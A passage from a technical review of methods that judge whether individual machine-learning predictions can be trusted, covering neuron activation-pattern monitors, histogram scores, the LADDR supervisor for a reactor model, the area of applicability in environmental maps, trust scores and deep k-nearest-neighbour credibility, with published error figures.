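Voxels depend on categories that engineers already record, such as frame and stringer, but a camera image has no such labels. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used the network's own activity instead. Many networks contain ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Each neuron is therefore either off (0) or on (1), and a layer produces a pattern of zeros and ones.

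After training, Cheng and colleagues run the training images through the network again and record the activation patterns in a layer near the output. They keep a separate set of patterns for each class, using only images that the network classifies correctly. When the network later classifies a new image as a stop sign, the monitor looks for the image's pattern in the stop-sign set and raises a warning if it isn't there.

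The patterns are stored in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that checks one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same results. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, no matter how many patterns the diagram holds. In practice, these diagrams can handle about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class score.

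An exact match is often too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns within a set Hamming distance of a stored one, the number of positions where two patterns differ. With a tolerance of one, the stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000. With 21 neurons, each stored pattern covers 22 patterns at a tolerance of one, 232 at two and 1,562 at three, out of about 2.1 million possible patterns. Cheng and colleagues choose the tolerance by raising it step by step and checking on validation images whether the remaining warnings coincide with errors.

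The experiments used MNIST handwritten digits and German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, the method monitored only the stop-sign class, using 21 of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Task | Tolerance | Images with a warning | Share of warnings that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
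| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Warnings become rarer and more often correct as the tolerance rises, but the monitor misses more errors. The network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 validation digits. With no tolerance, the monitor caught about 82 of these errors and raised 684 false alarms. At a tolerance of two, it raised 60 warnings, 19 of them for actual errors, and missed the other 100 errors.

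The stop-sign results look better, but they come from very few images. The percentages correspond to counts out of 240. Raising the tolerance from zero to three reduced the warnings from 79 to 11, while the number of errors caught fell only from eight to six. These figures may also be optimistic, because they come from the same validation images used to choose the tolerance.

Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning always means that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within the tolerance. The absence of a warning means much less, because a single similar training image is enough to prevent one, even if the network misclassified many other images with the same pattern. The patterns also discard the strength of each activation, so a neuron that barely responds is recorded the same way as one that responds a hundred times more strongly.

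The monitor later became part of the open-source toolkit described in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018). The toolkit organises evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The pattern monitor supplies evidence for the operating phase, when nobody knows the correct answers. For the data-collection phase, the toolkit uses cells much like voxels. Three kinds of weather, day or night, two lanes, three road shapes and a wet or dry surface make 72 combinations, so six photographs can cover at most 8.3% of them. The toolkit also counts pairs of conditions, such as rain at night. There are 57 pairs, and the same six photographs cover 32. Audi used a proprietary version on a highway-driving component, but *nn-dependability-kit* gives no warning rates for it.

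### A histogram for each neuron

Histograms of individual neurons' activations keep some of the information about strength that on-off patterns lose. In *Models of Computational Profiles*, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. For every class and every neuron in the layer before the output, they built a histogram of the activations on the training images. When the network classifies a new image, each neuron's activation falls into one bin of its histogram for the predicted class, and each bin has a probability. They multiplied these probabilities and took the negative logarithm, so a high score means that the activations are unusual for that class.

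For ordinary test images, the average score in each class was between 457 and 633, close to the training averages. Images made of random pixels averaged between 1,180 and 2,658, and the score separated them from the training images almost perfectly. It did much less well on photographs that Merlo and colleagues had rotated until the network misclassified them. The AUROC against training images was about 0.997 for rotated photographs that the network took for trousers, but only about 0.63 for those it took for sandals. Many of the misclassified photographs produced activations that looked quite normal.

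Multiplying the probabilities treats the neurons as independent within each class. Suppose two neurons are each on for half of the training images, but never for the same image. The product gives both being on a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although this has never happened. Comparison with stored on-off patterns would detect this combination at zero tolerance. The opposite problem arises when ten neurons respond almost identically. One unusual feature of the image then lowers the product through all ten neurons, much as duplicated features inflate a distance.

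Separate histograms are attractive because they save memory. In *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023) store only the bin edges and counts for each neuron. For a new activation, they calculate what share of the known activations were at least as large. They can only give this share as a range, because the histogram doesn't record where each activation lies within its bin. For example, if 30 of 1,000 known activations are in the same bin as the new one and 20 are in higher bins, the share is between about 2% and 5%. In a network that generates artworks, this method reduced memory use from 669 to 484 megabytes for 1,000 neurons and made the calculation up to about four times faster. The original activations are no longer needed, which may help if the data are private, but without them nobody can find the particular examples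 that support a prediction.

### A data supervisor for a reactor model

The fuel in a nuclear reactor is hottest along its centreline. Operators need to estimate the peak temperature there when a coolant pump slows down, because it can't be measured. In *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), researchers at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory, paired a neural network that makes this estimate with a check called LADDR (Laplacian distributed decay for reliability). They call it a "data supervisor" because it accepts or rejects each prediction according to how close it is to the training data.

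The score depends on the distance D between the new case x′ and the nearest training example x:

L = exp(−2D), where D = √[(x′ − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − x)].

This looks like the covariance-adjusted distance, but here the user chooses V, a diagonal matrix whose entries set how quickly the score decays along each feature. The score is 1 for an exact match, 0.37 at D = 0.5, and 0.14 at D = 1. Chen and colleagues let engineers set V through an "extrapolation diameter", the width of the interval around a training example within which the score stays above 0.2. If a training example lies at 0.5 and the diameter is 0.36, the score reaches 0.2 at 0.32 and 0.68. With a cutoff of 0.5, the check would accept new cases up to about 0.08 away on either side.

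The demonstration used simulations of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, whose two pumps push liquid sodium through the core. In each simulation, one pump slowed down and the other sped up to compensate. The network predicted the peak fuel temperature from the coolant temperature above the core and the total flow, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 10°C. Chen and colleagues deliberately made the network inaccurate so that LADDR would have errors to detect. The first data set had 1,024 simulations in which the failing pump kept at least 51.6% of its normal speed. The second had 250 simulations of more severe failures, in which the speed fell to between 0 and 38.7% of normal. The network trained on 10% of the first set and none of the second.

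On the first data set, the network got 4,719 of 19,475 test predictions wrong, or 24%. LADDR rejected 4,084 of those errors and 931 correct predictions. Of the predictions it accepted, 4.4% were wrong. On the more severe cases, LADDR accepted half of the predictions, and 5.5% of those were wrong. But it also rejected 3,783 correct predictions, more than a third of the correct ones, because the network often extrapolated successfully.

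The distance includes the fuel temperature as a third coordinate alongside the two inputs. In a real reactor that temperature is unknown, so the network's prediction is used instead. LADDR therefore checks both that a similar training example exists and that its temperature is close to the predicted one. This probably explains much of its success, since a prediction that is far off will differ from the labels near it. The tuning results also support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues optimised the diameters for three different goals, only the diameter for temperature changed. The narrowest setting accepted no wrong predictions but rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. The widest rejected no correct predictions, but 11.6% of those it accepted were wrong.

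An accurate network would make smaller errors that are harder to detect this way, so the results may not hold for a network good enough to use. Chen and colleagues have also tested LADDR only in three dimensions.

### What a certifier can conclude

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a monitor should be judged by how well it detects wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs. The published counts make it possible to judge the pattern monitor and LADDR this way, but their tasks are too different to rank the two methods. Lacasa and colleagues report no such figures for voxels.

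| Check | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Error rate before the check | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, digits, tolerance 0 | 69% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Patterns, digits, tolerance 2 | 16% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| LADDR, similar cases | 87% | 6.3% | 24% | 4.4% |
| LADDR, more severe cases | 90% | 36% | 27% | 5.5% |

Voxels are most useful before approval. They show a certifier which combinations of frame and stringer the data covers, and whether the reported test error comes from a fair test. They provide no evidence about whether a particular prediction is right.

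Anyone with the network and the training images can verify what the pattern monitor reports about each prediction, but these reports are only statistically linked to errors. Cheng and colleagues point out that their finding that 31.66% of warnings on digits accompanied errors applies in operation only if the new images resemble the validation images. A warning system is needed most when the new images differ from the validation images.

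LADDR shows a certifier how far each prediction may be from the nearest training example, feature by feature. Engineers can then choose between accepting more errors and rejecting more correct predictions. The score does not estimate the probability of an error, so a value of 0.8 does not mean the prediction has an 80% chance of being right.

Both runtime checks look for similar examples in the training data, so neither shows whether anyone has tested the network near a new input. Both can also accept an input based on a single training example.

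### Later runtime monitors

Newer monitors are mostly designed to keep more information than the on-off patterns of 2018. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, build on a 2019 method that records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. For simple ReLU networks, they group training examples whose on-off patterns have a small Hamming distance. For image networks, they group examples by how much of the image activates each channel, a set of neurons that detect the same feature in different places. They then give each group a box that spans the lowest to highest value of every monitored quantity. A new input's score is the number of values that fall outside the best-fitting box for its predicted class.

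This improves on the 2018 monitor by taking the strength of activations into account and giving a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the score had an AUROC of 0.94 for separating familiar images from very different ones, such as handwritten digits, and 0.91 for more similar photographs. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 0.88 and 0.77. But these figures measure novelty detection, so they can't show whether the boxes catch more errors than the patterns did.

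A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good performance when false alarms have to be rare. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) found that the spread of a network's output probabilities separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.84. When they limited false alarms to 1% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, this measure detected 2.8% of the house numbers.

TERMon is a small hardware circuit that monitors eight summary features, such as the contrast of the image and the largest activation in one layer. It flags a prediction if any feature falls outside its normal range for the predicted class. With a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged only 13.6% of the house numbers. It was much better at detecting damage to the network, flagging at least 66.5% of predictions when random changes to the stored weights seriously reduced accuracy. A check on the raw inputs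 alone would miss such damage, because the damage doesn't change the inputs.

Sateesan and Dushku had first tried an approach closer to that of Cheng and colleagues. They reduced each prediction to a 24-bit pattern and accepted the prediction if its pattern was close to one of five typical patterns. To keep false alarms rare, they needed a tolerance of 10 bits, at which each typical pattern covered 27.1% of all possible patterns. A stored stop-sign pattern with a tolerance of three bits covers less than 0.1%. Storing many patterns with a small tolerance describes the training data more precisely than storing a few with a large one, but takes more memory.

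Their experiments also show that checking features separately can be an advantage. A check on contrast alone detected 82.4% of images with severely altered contrast, while a covariance-adjusted distance over all eight features detected 27.6%, because the other seven diluted the effect. Separate checks work well when one feature is far outside its range, but they would miss an unusual combination such as the hot, quiet pump.

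*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) uses decision diagrams for a different purpose, to search quickly for earlier inputs within a fixed distance of a new one. The diagram works on a coarse grid and can return inputs that are slightly too far away, so a second step calculates exact distances and removes those inputs. The diagram can also take in new inputs during operation, whereas the 2018 monitor fixed its patterns after training. So far the method works only when distance means the largest difference in any single coordinate.

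The survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) compares 16 monitors and concludes that no single one covers every risk. It lists only three as detecting ordinary misclassifications or missed objects. Most of the others target unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks. The survey classes Cheng and colleagues' 2018 monitor as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, although the monitor's published tests measured how many of its warnings coincided with misclassifications.

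## Distance and neighbour counts in environmental maps

To make an environmental map, ecologists measure something, such as the number of plant species, at a few hundred sites and train a model to predict it from variables known everywhere, such as rainfall and temperature. They then run the model on every cell of a grid that may cover a whole continent. Many of those cells are very different from any measured site. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, give the example of a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data has no samples from either.

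Field samples also tend to be clustered, which can make the reported accuracy too high. Random cross-validation splits the samples at random into groups called folds, then tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. If ten samples come from one valley, a model tested on one of them has usually been trained on others from that valley. The test therefore measures accuracy inside the sampled valleys, but most of the map lies outside them.

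Spatial cross-validation holds out whole regions rather than random samples, and the measured accuracy can be much lower. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a global nematode map for which the share of variation explained (R²) was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. For a map of leaf area per unit of leaf mass, R² was 0.62 and 0.30. Both estimates are averages, so neither can show which parts of a map to trust.

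### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma proposed a way to mark the part of a map where the cross-validated error should hold. They call it the *area of applicability*, and the idea resembles the applicability domain in chemistry. The calculation has five steps:

1. Standardise each predictor, using the training data.
2. Multiply each standardised predictor by its importance in the model. For a random forest, this is the increase in squared error when one shuffles that predictor's values at random.
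3. Measure the distance d from the map cell to the nearest training point in these weighted coordinates.
4. Divide by the average distance d̄ between all pairs of training points. This gives the *dissimilarity index*, DI = d / d̄.
5. Calculate the same index for every training point, measuring to the nearest training point in a different fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers.

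A cell belongs to the area of applicability if its index is no higher than the threshold, which is the largest training index that is not an outlier. Outliers are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the lower and upper quartiles of the training indices are 0.2 and 0.4, the outlier limit is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If the largest training index below that limit is 0.66, the threshold is 0.66. If the average distance between training points is 124 and a new cell is 114 from its nearest one, its index is 114 / 124 = 0.92, so it falls outside the area.

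The fifth step connects the distance to the model's measured performance. During cross-validation, the model predicts each held-out point using only data from the other folds, so the distance to the nearest point in another fold is how far the held-out point was from the available data. A cell inside the area is about as close to the training data as the points on which the model was tested.

In Meyer and Pebesma's demonstration, the importance weights ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a difference of one standard deviation counted eight times as much in the most important predictor as in the least important. The weighted index correlated at 0.71 with the true absolute error, compared with 0.62 for the unweighted index.

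To test the method, Meyer and Pebesma needed to know the true value in every cell, so they simulated it. They constructed 81 artificial quantities across Europe from six climate variables, and trained random forests on 25 to 100 randomly placed samples, using 19 climate variables as predictors. With three draws at each of four sample sizes, this made 972 maps. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validated error, while the error outside was considerably larger. In one map with 50 samples, the cross-validated error was 0.08 for a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. (These and the later map errors are root-mean-square errors.)

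The result is for the average error over the area, and errors at individual places inside it can be much larger. Meyer and Pebesma also fitted curves that convert the index into an expected error, but across the 972 maps these estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 with the true errors inside the area. They describe the area as a precondition for reliable predictions and not a guarantee. The simulations also favoured the method, because the artificial quantities depended entirely on the predictors, while real data contain noise and depend on causes missing from the predictors.

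The exact boundary is partly a convention. In the 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma tried six cutoffs and chose the 95th percentile of the training indices, because the errors inside the resulting area almost exactly matched the cross-validated errors. The published version uses the outlier rule.

### One neighbour or many

The dissimilarity index depends on a single training point, so it has the same weakness that led Schultz and colleagues to reject simple distances. A cell with thirty training points nearby can have the same index as a cell with only one, even though an unusual measurement at that one site could distort the prediction for the second cell. Meyer and Pebesma listed this among the method's open problems.

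*Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by counting neighbours. The *local point density* (LPD) is the number of training points whose distance from the new cell, divided by d̄, is within the threshold for the area of applicability. The count is zero outside the area and at least one inside. It works like the cell counts in the pump example, except that the region is centred on the new input.

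Schumacher and colleagues preferred a count to a kernel density estimate because they consider kernel estimates impractical with many predictors. A count may save little computation, since their method also calculates the distance from every cell to every training point, which they acknowledge is slow for large data sets. Its clearer advantage is that it is easier to interpret than a density, although turning it into a confidence bound takes further work.

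### How well counts and distances predicted errors

Schumacher and colleagues tested the neighbour count on a simulated map of Europe with 82,405 cells. They trained one random forest on 100 randomly placed samples and another on ten clusters of ten samples, and chose the cross-validation folds to suit each design.

| | Random samples | Clustered samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated error | 0.054 | 0.105 |
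| True error, whole map | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| True error inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Threshold for the index | 0.411 | 0.771 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90% | 96–97% |
| Average count per map cell | 18 | 31 |

With random samples, the true error over the whole map was almost twice the cross-validated error. This is surprising because random cross-validation should work well when the samples are random. The table implies that the tenth of the map outside the area had an error of about 0.29 and contributed about 83% of the total squared error. The 100 samples probably missed some rare climates, so no fold could test the model on them. Excluding the cells outside the area lowered the true error to 0.044, slightly below the cross-validated error.

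With clustered samples, the cross-validated error was close to the true error for the whole map. Inside the area, the true error was about a quarter lower than the cross-validated error. Both results come from a single set of samples, so another set could give different results.

Neighbour counts are not comparable between the two designs. Cells on the clustered map had more neighbours on average but worse predictions. One reason is that that map's threshold was nearly twice as high, so points could be much farther away, relative to the average training distance, and still count as similar. Another is that 31 neighbours could come from just four clusters of similar samples. The repeated complexes in Janet and colleagues' data cause the same problem.

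Within each design, cells with few neighbours had errors above the cross-validated average, and cells with many had errors well below it. To compare the count with the index, Schumacher and colleagues sorted the training points by each measure and calculated the cross-validated error in sliding windows of five points. They fitted a curve to these errors and compared it with the true errors of map cells in the same windows. With random samples, the R² was 0.74 for the count and 0.57 for the index; with clustered samples, it was 0.71 and 0.40.

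The count does better on these figures, but they are averages over groups of cells, and the groups differ between the two measures, so we can't tell from them how well either measure would rank individual predictions. On the clustered map, the curve based on counts also greatly overestimated the error in some areas. A prediction with a low count can still be good, because one training point may be enough where there is little noise and the predicted quantity changes slowly.

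### Plant species in South America

Schumacher and colleagues then applied both measures to a map of plant species richness in South America. The training data came from 703 sites, and the map had 226,962 cells. The random forest used elevation and four measures of temperature and rainfall. In cross-validation, its R² was 0.53 and its error was about 32 species.

The dissimilarity index was highest in Patagonia, parts of the Andes and short stretches of the west coast, and some of these places fell outside the area of applicability. They also had low neighbour counts. The two measures conflicted in the western Amazon, where the index was low but so was the count, because each cell was similar to at least one training site but not to many. A map that hid only the cells outside the area of applicability would still include these predictions, without showing how few sites supported them.

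Nobody knows the true number of species in every cell, so this case can't confirm that predictions in the western Amazon are worse. The count does show ecologists where more fieldwork would be useful. Both measures are available in CAST, a free package for the programming language R (*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, 2024).

### The choice of folds and weights

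Both measures depend on how the user divides the data for cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma showed this with 500 samples clustered around 50 locations. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, because each held-out point had a close neighbour in another fold. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area, though somewhat low.

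A user can enlarge the area of applicability by making the cross-validation folds more different from each other, without collecting any data or improving the model, but this also raises the expected error. A map of the area is therefore hard to interpret without the error estimate from the same folds.

Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing cross-validation folds that match the map. In one such method, the distances from held-out samples to the remaining ones are distributed similarly to those from map cells to the nearest sample. The result is close to random cross-validation when the samples are spread evenly, but the folds are farther apart when the samples are clustered.

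They tested this by predicting simulated forest biomass in part of the Amazon with four sampling designs, repeating each test 100 times. Spatial folds overestimated the error when the samples were random, and random folds underestimated it when the samples were clustered. The matched folds gave reliable estimates for every design except the one where the model had to predict a new region. There, even spatial and matched folds underestimated the error, because the samples didn't include conditions like those in the new region. Restricting the comparison to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error.

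The count also depends on the importance weights. Two models trained on the same data can rely on different predictors, so the same cell can have a different count for each model. Schumacher and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a difference in a predictor should matter more if the model relies on that predictor. But it makes the count harder to use as a general description of the data. For this reason, *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) treats the count as a complementary diagnostic rather than a general-purpose variable for designing validation.

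Weights can hide unfamiliar conditions, just as a network's activations can. If all the samples come from lowlands, the model may give altitude zero importance, and a mountain's altitude then adds nothing to its distance from the samples.

Transforming a variable can change the area of applicability even when the predictions stay the same. For example, replacing rainfall with its logarithm changes the distances between data points but not a random forest's predictions, because each tree uses only the order of the values.

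### From random forests to neural networks

The error figures from both simulation studies are for random forests. The calculation could also be used with a neural network that has a modest number of meaningful inputs, since shuffling a predictor and measuring the increase in error works for any model. However, the network's errors far from the data could be much larger. A random forest averages training labels, so its predictions stay within the range of those labels, whereas a network can predict values outside that range unless someone builds in a limit.

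For satellite images, researchers measure distance between a network's internal activations, as Janet and colleagues did in chemistry. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026), Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues used a pretrained network that summarises a year of satellite data for each pixel in 128 numbers. They trained a set of decision trees on these numbers, along with terrain and road data, to find old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. The area of applicability covered 98.4% of the forest in the study region, but 65% of forest across the whole Carpathian range and 18% of forest below 400 metres.

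Their validation also shows how hard it is to decide what accuracy to expect inside the area. Average precision, a summary of precision over all levels of recall, was 0.84 when they tested the model on separate blocks of land. It fell to 0.73 when they also removed training data within 10 km of each test block. The lower figure is probably the better guide to accuracy in forests elsewhere in the Carpathians, even those inside the area.

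Distances between activations can be misleading if one number represents several unrelated things. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied a similar network that produces 64 numbers per pixel. They compared each number with 20 groups of land types, such as water and cropland, and found that a typical number was related to 12 of the groups. A field could therefore appear close to a forest in the training data. They trained a second network to convert the 64 numbers into a larger set of more specific features, only a few of which are active for any pixel, and calculated the area of applicability from those features. They concluded that the method was not yet reliable enough for practical use.

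In *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on deep networks, using 480,038 satellite images from ten European countries. The three tasks were listing the types of land cover in an image, estimating how much of each type it contained, and labelling every pixel. With ordinary distance to the nearest neighbour, the error on accepted images was about 9% above the reference error. The increase for rejected images was 18 to 44 percentage points larger, depending on the task. The check therefore separated better predictions from worse ones, but the reference error only approximated the error on accepted images.

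Using more neighbours did not help. When Görgen and colleagues based the score on 200 neighbours instead of one, the gap between accepted and rejected images shrank by about 7 points for listing land types and 3 for labelling pixels, and hardly changed for estimating amounts. Local point density counts neighbours within a fixed distance, so this doesn't directly contradict the results for that measure. The training set also had 237,871 images instead of 100 field samples, so isolated neighbours may have been less of a problem.

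## Whether the nearest labelled examples agree with the predicted class

Neither the dissimilarity index nor the neighbour count uses the labels of nearby examples. If a network classifies a pump reading as faulty and the forty closest labelled readings are all labelled healthy, both measures still show good support. Several methods therefore compare the predicted class with those of the neighbours. They do not check whether the network classified those neighbours correctly, which would require a record of its errors.

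### The trust score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a score that works with any trained classifier. The score needs only the predicted class and a set of labelled examples, which can be training or validation data.

The calculation first removes outliers from each class. It estimates the density at each example from the ten nearest examples of the same class, and drops the fraction α of examples with the lowest densities. Jiang and colleagues chose α by cross-validation.

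It then measures the distance from the new input to the closest remaining example of each class, and computes

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

The score is above 1 when the predicted class is the closest one. If another class is closer, the score is below 1, so the prediction may be wrong.

Suppose the network classifies a pump reading as healthy, and the closest healthy example is 0.3 away. A healthy example mislabelled as faulty is 0.1 away, and the next closest faulty example is 0.9 away. Without the filter, the score is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, a false alarm. The mislabelled example lies far from the other faulty ones, so the filter probably removes it, and the score becomes 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. However, the filter can also remove genuine examples of rare conditions such as cold starts, and correct predictions for later cold starts may then look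 suspicious.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved that the score can show whether a classifier agrees with the best possible classifier. This Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable class for a given input, so if 70% of pumps with a certain reading are healthy, it predicts "healthy" for that reading and is wrong 30% of the time.

Leaving out an error term that shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows, the theorem states that

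- if the trust score is below 1 − γ, the classifier disagrees with the best possible one;
- if the trust score is above 1 / (1 − γ), the two agree.

The constant γ describes how cleanly distance separates the classes. If γ is 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem gives no guarantee for scores between them.

The theorem requires several conditions. Apart from some noise, the examples of each class must lie on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the input. The share of noise must be smaller than α so the filter can remove it. The density must also behave regularly at the edge of each class's dense region, and every class must have a nonzero probability. Whenever an input's distance to one class's dense region is less than 1 − γ times its distance to another's, the closer class must be the more probable one.

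The conclusion depends mostly on this last condition, because it assumes that relative distance identifies the more probable class. The condition must hold for every possible input, including those far from all the labelled examples, where nobody can check it. Whether it holds also depends on the feature space.

The theorem applies only when there are enough examples. One term in the error bound is proportional to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the surface. Halving that term takes 2^(2d) times as many examples, or 16 times as many when d = 2 and about a million times when d = 10.

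Even when all the conditions hold, a prediction with a high score can still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues point out that every classifier will struggle where the best possible classifier has a high error rate. Their score can identify unreasonable predictions, but not reasonable ones that happen to be wrong.

### Where the score beat the classifier's confidence

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five small standard data sets, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They used half of each data set to compute the score and the other half to evaluate it. They ranked the test examples by trust score, then measured how often the classifier was right on those above each percentile and how often it was wrong on the lowest-scoring ones.

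The trust score identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's confidence did. It also beat a simpler ratio that compares the two closest classes without using the prediction. However, when Jiang and colleagues trained a network for longer on handwritten digits, the score's advantage over confidence shrank as accuracy rose.

The results were much weaker on images. The networks correctly classified 99.07% of MNIST digits, 95.45% of photographed house numbers, 93.56% of CIFAR-10 images and 70.48% of CIFAR-100 images. Jiang and colleagues measured distances between activations in the last layers and skipped the filter because it did not help. They concluded that on such data the score may offer little or no improvement over confidence. They describe CIFAR-100 as "essentially a negative result", although a good warning would have been most useful there because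 that network made the most errors.

A likely reason is that distances in the last layers contain much the same information as the confidence. One of the layers tested holds the logits, the raw class scores that softmax converts into probabilities. If a network mistakes a picture of a dog for a cat, the picture's activations in these layers probably resemble those of cat pictures. Its nearest labelled examples will then be cats and agree with the wrong prediction.

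### The same ratio at different distances

The trust score also doesn't show how large the distances are. Distances of 1 and 2 give a score of 2, and so do distances of 100 and 200.

Suppose that, on a single axis, healthy readings cluster tightly around 0 and faulty ones around 3. A reading at 1 is one unit from the healthy cluster and two from the faulty one, so a prediction of "healthy" scores 2/1 = 2. The same prediction for a reading at −3 also scores 6/3 = 2, although that reading lies well outside the labelled data.

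Much farther from both clusters, the ratio approaches 1. At −97, the distances are 97 and 100, and the score is 1.03. A reading halfway between the clusters scores about the same, so the operator can't tell from a score near 1 whether the reading is borderline or far from both clusters. Reporting the distance to the predicted class alongside the ratio would distinguish the two cases.

### Neighbours at every layer

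Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for neighbours at every layer of the network instead of only near the end. They reasoned that when a network misclassifies an input, some layer must have moved the input's representation from the true class towards the wrong one. Neighbours in earlier layers may therefore still have the correct label, even when those in the last layer have the wrong one.

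For each layer, the method finds the 75 training examples whose activations are closest in direction to those of the new input. For each possible class, it then counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different label. A high count means the training data gives that class little support.

To judge whether a count is unusually high, Papernot and McDaniel compared it with counts from a calibration set of 750 or 850 labelled images. For each of these images, they counted the neighbours that disagreed with its true label. The score for a candidate class j is then

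p(j) = share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the new input's count for j.

The method predicts the class with the highest p, and that value is the prediction's *credibility*. The prediction's *confidence* is one minus the second-highest p. The comparison comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration set to guarantee average error rates.

Suppose a pump network has three layers, so each reading has 225 neighbours in total, and the calibration set contains 750 readings.

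| | Ordinary reading | Unusual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours labelled healthy | 210 | 135 |
| Neighbours labelled faulty | 15 | 90 |
| Disagreeing with "healthy" | 15 | 90 |
| Calibration readings with at least that count | 300 | 30 |
| p(healthy) | 40% | 4% |
| Disagreeing with "faulty" | 210 | 135 |
| Calibration readings with at least that count | 0 | 15 |
| p(faulty) | 0% | 2% |
| Credibility of "healthy" | 40% | 4% |
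| Confidence | 100% | 98% |

Confidence is high for both readings because "faulty" fits both badly. Only credibility shows that "healthy" also fits the unusual reading badly.

A credibility of 40% is quite normal and doesn't mean the prediction has a 40% chance of being right. If new readings come from the same source as the calibration set, at most about 5% of them should have a credibility below 5%. An operator who flags everything below that value should therefore get false alarms on at most about 5% of ordinary readings.

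### Credibility on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST digits, house numbers and German traffic signs. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points when they used the method's predictions instead of the network's. They then gave the digit and house-number networks images unlike their training data. The table compares average credibility with the average softmax probability of the predicted class.

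| Network's task | Unfamiliar images | Softmax probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower in every row, but the two columns use different scales. On ordinary test images, the softmax probability was almost always above 80%, while the credibility of ordinary house numbers was spread over the whole range. A fall in softmax probability from above 80% to 33% is also a clear signal, so the averages don't show which score better separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

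High credibility helped to find labelling mistakes. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test images for cases where the method gave high credibility to a class other than the recorded one. They found images with wrong or ambiguous labels among the digits and house numbers, but none among the traffic signs.

People can also inspect the neighbours directly. An earlier study found that a widely used image network labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and linked the error to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked at the ten nearest training images in the predicted class. All ten showed basketball players, seven black and three white, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When the researchers cropped the football out of the picture, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players on grass. They concluded that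 the ball had contributed to the original prediction, perhaps in addition to skin colour.

People can deliberately design inputs that look well supported, so agreement among neighbours does not prove that an input is genuine.

### When there are no neighbours

Credibility depends only on the labels of the 75 nearest examples, so an input far from all the training data can still have high credibility if those labels agree.

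Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, compared this approach with a ball of fixed radius. The ball contains every training example within a set distance of the new input, so it can be empty. The researchers, at the industrial company GE, looked for neighbours in one to three layers of the network and gave each prediction one of three ratings:

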